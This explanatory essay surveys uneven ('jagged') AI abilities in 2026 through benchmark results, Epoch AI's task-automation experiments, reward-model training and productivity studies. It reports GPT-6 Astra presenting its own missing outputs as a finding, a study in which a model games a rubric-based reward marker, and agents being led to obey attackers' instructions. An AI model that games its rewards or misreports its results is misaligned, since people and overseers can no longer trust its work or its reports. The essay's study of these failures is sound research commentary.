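This reply is right about the definition, but it doesn't show that the index separates machines from people. An individual person's J is hardly ever zero. If skill at the two tests were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about one person in five would have a J of 0.91 or more, and about one in thirty 1.50 or more. The true shares are probably smaller, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Still, a model's index means little unless it can be compared with the typical index of individual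 people, which Morris and colleagues don't provide.

A better reply is that AI's strengths and weaknesses come in unfamiliar combinations. A statistician may write badly, but her employer can safely assume that she will notice when a fifth of her data is missing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra compared other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Few people who could design and program the experiment would have made that mistake. J can't represent this unusual combination of skill and error, because it only measures how far apart the scores are.

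### Ordinary work at a research group

In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, tried to hand over his job to the best agents available, and they failed every task. The experiment was part of Epoch AI's attempt to find out how much of its own work AI can do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommended using this method more generally, by taking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. The judgements are subjective, as are most judgements about whether a colleague's work is good enough.

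In a larger version that followed in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

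Epoch graded the results against rubrics, which list the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65 per cent of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. In the design tasks, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much information into a graph, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, though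 the open-weight ones struggled even with those.

Partial credit can make a model look much closer to finishing a job than it is. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 84 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 3 per cent of the time. A similar gap appeared on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its projects would take people weeks, and the models had to work from thousands of fragments, such as emails and meeting transcripts, with some requirements hidden across many source files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, met a larger share of the requirements than any rival but met all of them on just 3 per cent of tasks.

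Epoch's average also leaves out some of what AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets an acceptable result in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep dropping tasks once AI can do them, the average may stay well below 100 per cent even as AI takes over more of the work.

In Hong's November report on newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard of a paid contractor, but not to that of an Epoch employee. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an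 agent that has to decide when a job is done.

The 17 points call for some caution because the set has only 11 tasks. A model could gain that much by going from zero to full marks on just under two of them, and with a single attempt at each, luck could have affected the result. But it isn't surprising that two models with the same overall index differ in practice. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split the index by subject for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The overall score would have misled a company choosing a model to write its software.

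The ranking also depends on who writes the test. Fable 5.2 is well ahead on Epoch's office-work tasks, but Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx. Both results can be right, and neither shows which model is better in general.

### Research work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures have the advantage of coming from work that had real consequences for the people who assigned it. They also show quick improvement. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents completed 46 per cent without human intervention in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

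Success rates on real work are harder to interpret than those on a fixed test, however, because researchers choose what to delegate. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed between March and October. If researchers learned which jobs the agents did well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. It could equally fall if growing trust led researchers to delegate harder jobs.

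The same problem affects the comparison between 79 and 25 per cent. The two kinds of work may differ in length and difficulty, and OpenAI's researchers may attempt more ambitious tasks with serving code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, treats the lower figure as a measure of core software engineering. That reading is too broad, because code that serves a model to millions of users is a specialised product that has to be fast as well as correct. The figures are good evidence that an agent's usefulness varies greatly within a single company, but they don't show how the pattern compares with that of human engineers.

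The agents can be useful even with a low success rate. In a hypothetical survey described by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents.

### Strengths and failures in late 2026

Outside these two organisations, the results range from perfect scores to failure on most tasks. The highest scores are in mathematics, abstract puzzles and hacking, and come from the announcement of OpenAI's September model, *GPT-6 Astra*. The lowest are on tests that require a complete piece of professional work.

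The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) covers a test in which agents must work through a nine-hour day at a simulated workplace, following the organisation's rules while their responsibilities change.

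| Work | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench) | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Strategy game Slay the Spire, base difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | 98% of runs won |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Simulated workdays (ORGWorld) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.6% of days completed |
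| Slay the Spire, hardest difficulty | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% of runs won |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% as good as a professional's |

The table shows roughly where systems do well, but its percentages aren't on a common scale. Converting them to z-scores would require the average and spread of human results on each test. A score of 98 per cent may mean that a model is very capable or that the test is now too easy to show the model's limits.

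How well AI plays Slay the Spire, a game in which players build a deck of cards and fight their way up a tower, depends heavily on the difficulty setting. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at base difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins only 20 per cent of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent, so someone who tested only base difficulty might wrongly conclude that AI had mastered the game.

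The game is almost a decade old, so the models' training data may include a lot of advice about it. The testers therefore tried its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95 per cent for top players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, so win rates in the two games aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the models weren't relying only on training data about the original.

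The freelance figure is somewhat dated. When the index first came out, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. Fable 5 raised that to 15.8 per cent, about double the 8.3 per cent of Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2 may well do better. But Fable 5 was still far from producing acceptable work on most of these projects.

The best models also perform much better than the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 per cent of the simulated workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20 per cent. Someone may correctly conclude that a cheap or free model is hopeless at office work but be wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

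### Which well-known failures still hold

Operating a computer is no longer a clear example of something AI can't do. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task in the simulations reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Astra's performance is good enough to be useful for filling in forms or updating customer records, provided that someone checks the result, since more than a quarter of the tasks still go wrong.

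Models can also work with equipment that has no manual. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. From the code of the keyboard's two control apps, Fable learned how to change the key colours and detect joystick movements. It then wrote six playable games on its first try.

In 2025, people often cited reading an analogue clock as an example of AI failure. The example is now unreliable because the scores from that time describe models that are several generations old. Visual reasoning has improved a lot since then. Gemini's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from 41 to 75 per cent in one generation, and GPT-6 Astra has an almost perfect score on the much newer ARC-AGI-3. But solving puzzles isn't the same as reading a clock in a photograph, so only testing current models on clocks would show whether the old weakness has gone.

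It is also unclear whether today's systems can run a small shop. Anthropic let a Claude model run one in its office in 2025, and the model lost money in the first trial. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business, which could have become a much harder version of the same test, but the project ended with a demonstration. Fable had started to set up scheduled tasks, but some of the continuing infrastructure that it assumed would be easy to create was not in place. Mollick also doesn't know how well it would have handled sales and marketing. He concludes that AI probably can't run a business consistently by itself yet, but suspects that he could make a real attempt at this one with a few hours of human work a week.

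## Why the gaps exist and whether they will close

Fable 5.2 wrote six working keyboard games on its first try, but nobody knows whether it could run Mollick's business. One likely cause of jaggedness is that a developer can give a model millions of practice attempts at programming and have a computer mark them all, whereas a business takes months or years to succeed or fail. Researchers have proposed several other causes, some of which look much easier to remove than others.

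### Practice that a computer can mark

Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, credits the rapid progress in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. With a proof written in a language that a computer can verify, it goes roughly like this:

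1. The model writes, say, 16 proofs of the same theorem.
2. A program checks them. A valid proof scores 1, and a proof with any invalid step scores 0.
3. Suppose four are valid, so the average score is 0.25. The valid proofs are then 0.75 above the average and the other twelve are 0.25 below it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that the model becomes more likely to write proofs like the four valid ones and less likely to write proofs like the others.
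5. The same happens with thousands of other theorems, without a person having to read any of the proofs.

For code, the checking program runs the model's code on test cases with known results. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method depends on having a correct answer to check against. The method also needs problems of the right difficulty. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same score, and the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one over another.

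Now suppose the model writes 16 business plans for a café. To score them in the same way, the developer would have to open 16 cafés and wait a few years. Even then the scores would be unreliable, because a café's success also depends on luck, such as whether roadworks close the street or a rival goes bankrupt. Averaging out the luck would take thousands of cafés, which no developer can afford.

Such tasks don't have to be intellectually difficult. Toner's example is planning a summer for two or three children, with camps of different lengths, mixed reviews and friends going to different places. At the other extreme, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to verify that a new concept was a breakthrough.

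### Scoring work that has no right answer

Developers can replace the missing answer with a rubric. For a question about a child's fever, an answer might earn points for giving the right dose of a medicine, stating the daily maximum and explaining when to see a doctor. Another AI model marks the answers, and training then proceeds as it does for proofs. The model being trained may learn to write answers that score well but don't help the parent.

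That happened in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models re-mark its answers. With a weaker marker, the model's scores rose steeply, but much of the gain was false. The stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the newly awarded credit at the start of the medical training and 65 per cent by the end. The marker's most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part. With a better marker, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

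The better marker could not correct faults in the rubrics. AI judges comparing medical answers preferred the trained model's on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, which are far easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead.

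The judges were AI models too, and the trained model was tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to Fable or Astra. Training models for work that is hard to check is more difficult but still possible, and the method can probably be improved. The better marker cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a study in which combining checkable problems with rubric-marked questions worked better than using either alone.

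### What the training data leaves out

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model has already learned from text, and text covers some parts of life much better than others. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, points out that the internet records what people do on computers but contains relatively little about the physical world. In late 2025, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, even though the car had to be at the shop to be repaired, a fact that hardly anyone writes down.

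*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that much of what is missing from training data is the thinking behind finished work. People seldom record how they noticed a mistake or why they gave up on an approach, so models are trained on the result without the process. The researchers asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess positions in which one move wins the game. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code, but they often filled the app with illegal positions. The positions were easy to check, and the models had even imported a chess library that could have tested them, but they lacked the habit of checking and didn't use it for that.

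Companies may overlook such weaknesses because they rarely test for them. Mineault and colleagues had an AI model sort the 37 benchmarks that three companies used when launching their models. They found only two that clearly tested abilities such as adapting to unfamiliar rules or working out what another person wants. They suggest training models on recordings of people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity during work. They don't know whether this would help, and propose testing it with about 500 hours of recordings before anyone spends much more.

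A capability gap caused by scarce training data is weak evidence about what AI can learn. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that some gaps persist only because developers have trained models too little in those abilities. But it predicts that bigger models may be no more even if their training keeps favouring the same abilities.

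### Context, adversaries and physical work

More training may not be enough when a job depends on the systems and people of a particular workplace. Toner contrasts programmers, who can paste a whole code base into a model, with a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. She has to use several awkward financial systems, know which guidance documents are out of date, and get exceptions from people who are more helpful if they know her. Very little of this is written down. Toner expects that a system built to do her job would have to be rebuilt for the next university.

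It also matters whether anyone wants the AI to fail. A model that helps a team of scientists has nobody working against it, while a customer-service agent may face fraudsters, and a military system has an enemy who benefits from deceiving it. If a model obeys one in 1,000 malicious instructions, a scientist may never notice the flaw, but an attacker can keep sending messages until one works. Toner accepts that models are becoming harder to trick, but thinks such attacks are already holding back the use of agents.

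Physical work is another source of unevenness, and it is hard to separate from mental work. Robots can already do some materials research, mixing powders or liquids and measuring the result. Toner's husband is a chemist whose experiments are less orderly. He builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. An experienced colleague could in principle advise him by video, so by a common definition the advice is purely mental work. But the advice draws on decades of handling equipment, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI matching it without similar experience.

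Progress in robotics has been slower than in software. In late November 2026, AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed were still a prediction. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that AI will be able to control such robots in 2027.

### Whether models generalise worse than people

People also have to learn from little data. Mineault and colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in about a dozen hours. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, therefore looks for the cause of jaggedness in how models learn. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, while a model's often doesn't. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically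 worse than people."

One of Mitchell's examples of brittleness comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, since small kiwis still count, but a model that subtracts them gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse with the added details. Mitchell thinks this brittleness arises because language models learn by passively predicting text, whereas people explore the world, intervene in it and care about the consequences.

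The kiwi result comes from models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Mitchell's explanation is also hard to test, because today's models don't only predict text. In reinforcement learning they also act and get feedback, even if only as a score. But her claim doesn't depend on this one example. More recently, Astra mistook its own missing data for a discovery in an experiment for Epoch AI, a case of expert skill without the ordinary caution people would expect to come with it.

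The better models generalise, the fewer gaps developers have to fix separately. If skill at proofs carries over to planning a budget, developers can train models on tasks that are easy to mark and expect their other skills to improve too. If it doesn't, they have to find data and a scoring method for each gap.

### Gaps that have already closed

Several weaknesses that looked serious have disappeared within a year or two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

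| Ability | Earlier weakness | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 2024: models solved hardly any problems in a high-school contest | Summer 2025: gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Game-like puzzles without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026: leading systems mastered none of them | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% |
| Famous open problems | Early 2026: models solved minor open problems, some perhaps only because nobody had tried | October 2026: AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours |

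The last of these would have surprised many mathematicians. Epoch AI's interview with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, covered whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Litt thought AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, and he may still be right. AI has closed much more of the gap in proving theorems than in deciding which theorems are worth proving. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics.

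Part of a gap can come from how a model is run, as results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles show. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 did better on them after two changes to its settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning. Testing it without those changes would have underestimated its abilities.

These examples support the training explanation, because in each one a computer or an expert can check whether an answer is right. AI systems have also improved at work that is harder to check, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but from a much lower level. The economist Alex Imas told Metz in April that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and many weaknesses that people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had gone by then. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) sensibly recommends repeating any test that agents have failed whenever a new model comes out.

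### Whether abilities are becoming more even

A system can improve at every task while its abilities remain just as uneven. METR, the testing organisation, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the horizon for 50 per cent success has doubled about every seven months since 2019, at broadly similar rates across nine benchmark areas.

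Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour in programming and one minute in using websites, and both double every seven months. After five doublings, or about three years, the horizons are 32 hours and 32 minutes. The programming horizon is still 60 times longer, but for an employer who only needs half-hour tasks done on websites, the gap that mattered has closed. Some of the disagreement about whether gaps will last comes from confusing the gap between two of a system's abilities with the gap between one ability and the level a job requires.

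The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether the gaps between abilities are narrowing. Mineault and colleagues compared the longest tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time with the longest they can complete 50 per cent of the time. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, the 50 per cent horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the 80 per cent horizon stayed about a fifth as long. They infer that models now make fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them. For example, a model that makes a fatal error in 1 per cent of steps completes a 69-step task half the time. If its error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, it completes a 693-step task half the time, although any error still ruins the task.

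For people, the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is about 0.04. If a person and a model both complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent on five-hour tasks, while the person's falls to that level on 25-hour tasks. That comparison is shaky because the human figure rests on two points of a curve. Taken literally, the figure implies that people fail a fifth of tasks lasting under four minutes, which suggests that some of the people were badly matched to the work. The finding that the ratio has hardly changed for AI doesn't depend on the human figure.

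The success rates that EconoTimes reported for OpenAI's agents can support either view of whether the gaps will close. The agents succeeded more often at two-to-four-hour tasks than at four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the difference hardly changed between March and October, rising from 10 to 11 percentage points. In relative terms, however, the gap shrank. The success rate on the longer tasks was 57 per cent of the rate on the shorter ones in March and 76 per cent in October.

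Models can also develop new strengths while old gaps close. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models gave more ideas on average, but the number also varied more from question to question. This is only weak evidence that abilities are becoming more uneven, because the number of ideas has no upper limit and its spread would tend to grow with the average. The models are also several generations old.

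The theory also conflicts with the small examples. Gemini's jaggedness index fell between two generations, but on only two tests. In the economist Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), greater scale leaves relative unevenness unchanged. Better measurements may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The weaker abilities are clearly improving, but it is not yet clear that they are catching up with the stronger ones.

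### Whether AI can repair its own weaknesses

The most ambitious argument that the gaps will close relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to fix its own weaknesses. Patel thinks this research suits AI even better than mathematics does. A company can objectively measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text outside its training data. An AI could persistently try one method after another and combine ideas from different fields, without having to invent a grand theory.

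Patel argues that automated AI research would produce AI that is good at more than AI research, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same models are now useful in many other fields. GPT-6 still can't edit his videos, but it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects automated research to produce a similar amount of progress in a single year.

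Cindy Wu objected on X that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel proposes measures such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also paid for a study of public training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without subject expertise.

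Patel's measures would capture how well a model learns in general, but Wu's objection still applies to taste and judgement. Nobody has a reliable score for whether a course website is fun, and Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment shows how a model can get worse while its score on an approximate measure rises.

There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's pace on well-scoped tasks had roughly doubled, and thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But AI is best at well-scoped tasks. These figures show that AI can speed up the kind of work it does well, but they don't show how quickly that work will reduce its weaknesses.

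Faster research would also help more with some causes of jaggedness than with others. It could produce methods that need less data or generalise better. It can't put Georgetown's unwritten rules into a training set, though it might produce an AI that learns them on the job, as Toner's colleague did. Whether researchers can build such an AI may matter more than any individual gap. Even if they do, attackers could use it too, and a chemist would still have to wait for each experiment to finish.

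Toner grants that the gaps might close and that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she thinks it could be very disruptive long before then. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and who can respond to the dangers. She therefore advises against waiting for AI to become good at everything before using it for safety research or for defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, because the abilities needed for that work could arrive late.

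## How uneven ability misleads users and forecasters

To follow Toner's advice, people would have to know what a system can already do. Uneven ability makes that hard to judge, because one good score can hide many failures and because people's instincts about each other's abilities often fail with machines.

### When an average conceals the failures

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks it can do correctly, and the planks between them sag more the longer they are. Suppose spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But in every 10 metres, a walker covers 2 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the span under the walker's feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can tolerate only an average below 6 metres, the engineer's figure wrongly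 suggests that the bridge is safe.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Bus passengers know it well, since more of them turn up during a long gap between buses than during a short one. Gans turns it into a model of AI errors:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer drifts randomly from one point to the next, so a known answer is a good guide nearby and a poor one further away.
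2. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap between neighbouring points is therefore 1/λ.
3. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, in proportion to the gap's length. The gap around a task therefore averages 2/λ.
4. Inside a gap of length X, the AI draws a straight line between the two answers it knows. At a distance d from one end, its expected squared error is d(X − d)/X, which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. The average over the whole gap is X/6.
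5. With 2/λ in place of X, the expected error is 1/(3λ). Someone who used the average gap of 1/λ would expect only half of that.

Doubling the AI's coverage, from λ to 2λ, halves the expected error. But the gap around a typical task is still twice the average gap, so the AI's relative unevenness stays the same. On the bridge, twice as many pylons would give spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still spend 80 per cent of the crossing on the long ones. This unchanged unevenness may be why users keep running into surprising failures while benchmark scores rise.

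The result depends on new knowledge being added at random points. If a developer spaced the same number of points evenly, every gap would be 1/λ long and the expected error would fall to 1/(6λ). Filling the largest gaps could therefore help as much as doubling the AI's knowledge.

Users can also gain a lot by learning which tasks the AI does badly. Suppose a perfect answer is worth £1, and a user would exactly break even by trusting the AI with every task. If the same user could see in advance how reliable each answer was, and skipped the bad ones, Gans's formulas give an average gain of about 34p per task. Real users partly do this already, since they stop bringing the AI tasks that went badly before, so their experience may be better than Gans's model predicts.

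An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a model from 2025, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again never worked on the third that it always failed, though a success rate of around 50 per cent might suggest to a user that it would.

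### Why experience with people is a poor guide

Employers infer one skill from another when they hire people, but a 2023 experiment showed that doing the same with AI can mislead users. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated over 40 per cent better. The researchers also designed a task that looked no harder but that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. It asked which of a company's brands to invest in, and the interview notes contained details that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got it right, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

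The experiment is more useful as evidence about people, because GPT-4 is many generations old and its failures don't show which tasks today's models get wrong. Many of the participants, who were professionals doing their own kind of work, accepted a wrong answer from a system that answered similar questions well.

Using AI regularly doesn't necessarily correct the misjudgement. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, while economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut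 their time by 20 per cent.

That slowdown also seems to be out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks seemed to take 18 per cent less time for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects to citing the 18 per cent as an established productivity gain, because METR itself considers the data unreliable.

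Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than the trial measured.

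People's own estimates are much higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. Both results could be true, because the trial covered only a few developers working on software they knew very well. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the trial's developers had been.

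METR has since piloted a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more on such work. But the task was easy to score, since anyone can time a program, and AI tends to do best on tasks that are easy to score.

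### The weakest step in a chain

Many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose an AI does each of nine steps correctly 99 per cent of the time and a tenth step correctly 50 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of completing the job is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46 per cent.

| Who does the work | Nine steps | Tenth step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 99% each | 50% | 46% |
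| AI with better strong steps | 99.9% each | 50% | 50% |
| AI with a better weak step | 99% each | 95% | 87% |
| Person | 90% each | 90% | 35% |
| AI, with a person at the tenth step | 99% each | 90% | 82% |

Cutting errors in the nine strong steps by 90% hardly raises the success rate, while improving the weak step nearly doubles it. A company that tests only the strong steps could announce a tenfold reduction in errors that its customers would barely notice.

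By the same arithmetic, smooth progress can have sudden effects. If a firm needs the whole job to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, it can't use the AI alone until the weak step reaches about 88 per cent. That step might improve from 50 to 85 per cent over several releases while the firm carried on as before. The next small gain would let the firm hand over all ten steps.

*The Shape of AI*, an article in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a real example. AI could already summarise a book well enough for a presentation, but it had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw slides with legible words, AI could suddenly make whole presentations in almost any style. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, called a problem that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient". Mollick expects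 AI companies to concentrate on such problems, which is another reason for AI's effects to come in sudden jumps.

A firm doesn't have to wait for AI to improve at its weak step, because a person can do that step. In the essay *On Jaggedness* (2026), Dominic Coey assumes that a job's output is the product of how well each step is done, and that the person or the AI does each step, whichever is better at it. In the table, the person and the AI each fail more than half the time when working alone, but together they succeed 82 per cent of the time.

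Unevenness can be an advantage when a person is available to help. The AI in the table averages about 94 per cent per step. If it were equally good at all ten steps, it would complete the job 54 per cent of the time, and a person who managed only 90 per cent at each step couldn't help. The uneven AI has one obvious step for the person to take over, though this helps only until the AI gets above 90 per cent at that step.

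For example, Mollick cites a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable instructions and support, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. It did in two days what would traditionally have taken about 12 years of work, and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Although those gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, a person still had to deal with them.

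Dividing the work this way requires someone to know which step the AI does poorly, and the consultants who trusted GPT-4 didn't know. Coey adds that some jobs are too messy to split, so a firm can only hand over bundles of tasks that mix the AI's strengths with its weaknesses. But AI might make jobs easier to split, for example by predicting when a person would do better.

The calculation also assumes that one failed step makes the whole job fail. If the AI can reliably check the weak step and try it a second time, and the two attempts are independent, its success rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent on that step and from 46 to 69 per cent on the whole job. Retrying helps with code that either runs or crashes, but much less with a business plan, because a plan is harder to check.

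### Judging by the best or the worst result

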